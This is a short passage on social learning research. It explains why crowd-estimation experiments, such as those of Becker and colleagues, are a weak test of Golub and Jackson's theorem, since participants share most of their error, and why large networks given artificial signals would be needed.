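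Golub and Jackson's theorem is about what happens as a society grows, so testing it would mean running the same experiment with 40 people, then 400, then 4,000. Questions about jars and crowds would be a poor choice for this. If the first estimates had been independent and unbiased, the mean of 40 of them would typically have missed the truth by about an eighth of a standard deviation. In Becker and colleagues' groups it missed by 0.70 standard deviations. People shared nearly all of that error, so even with perfectly equal influence, larger groups would have been hardly more accurate than small ones. A fair test needs questions on which people's errors cancel. Experimenters can arrange this by handing out artificial signals, as they did with the coloured balls, but they would need to do so in networks of hundreds or thousands of people.
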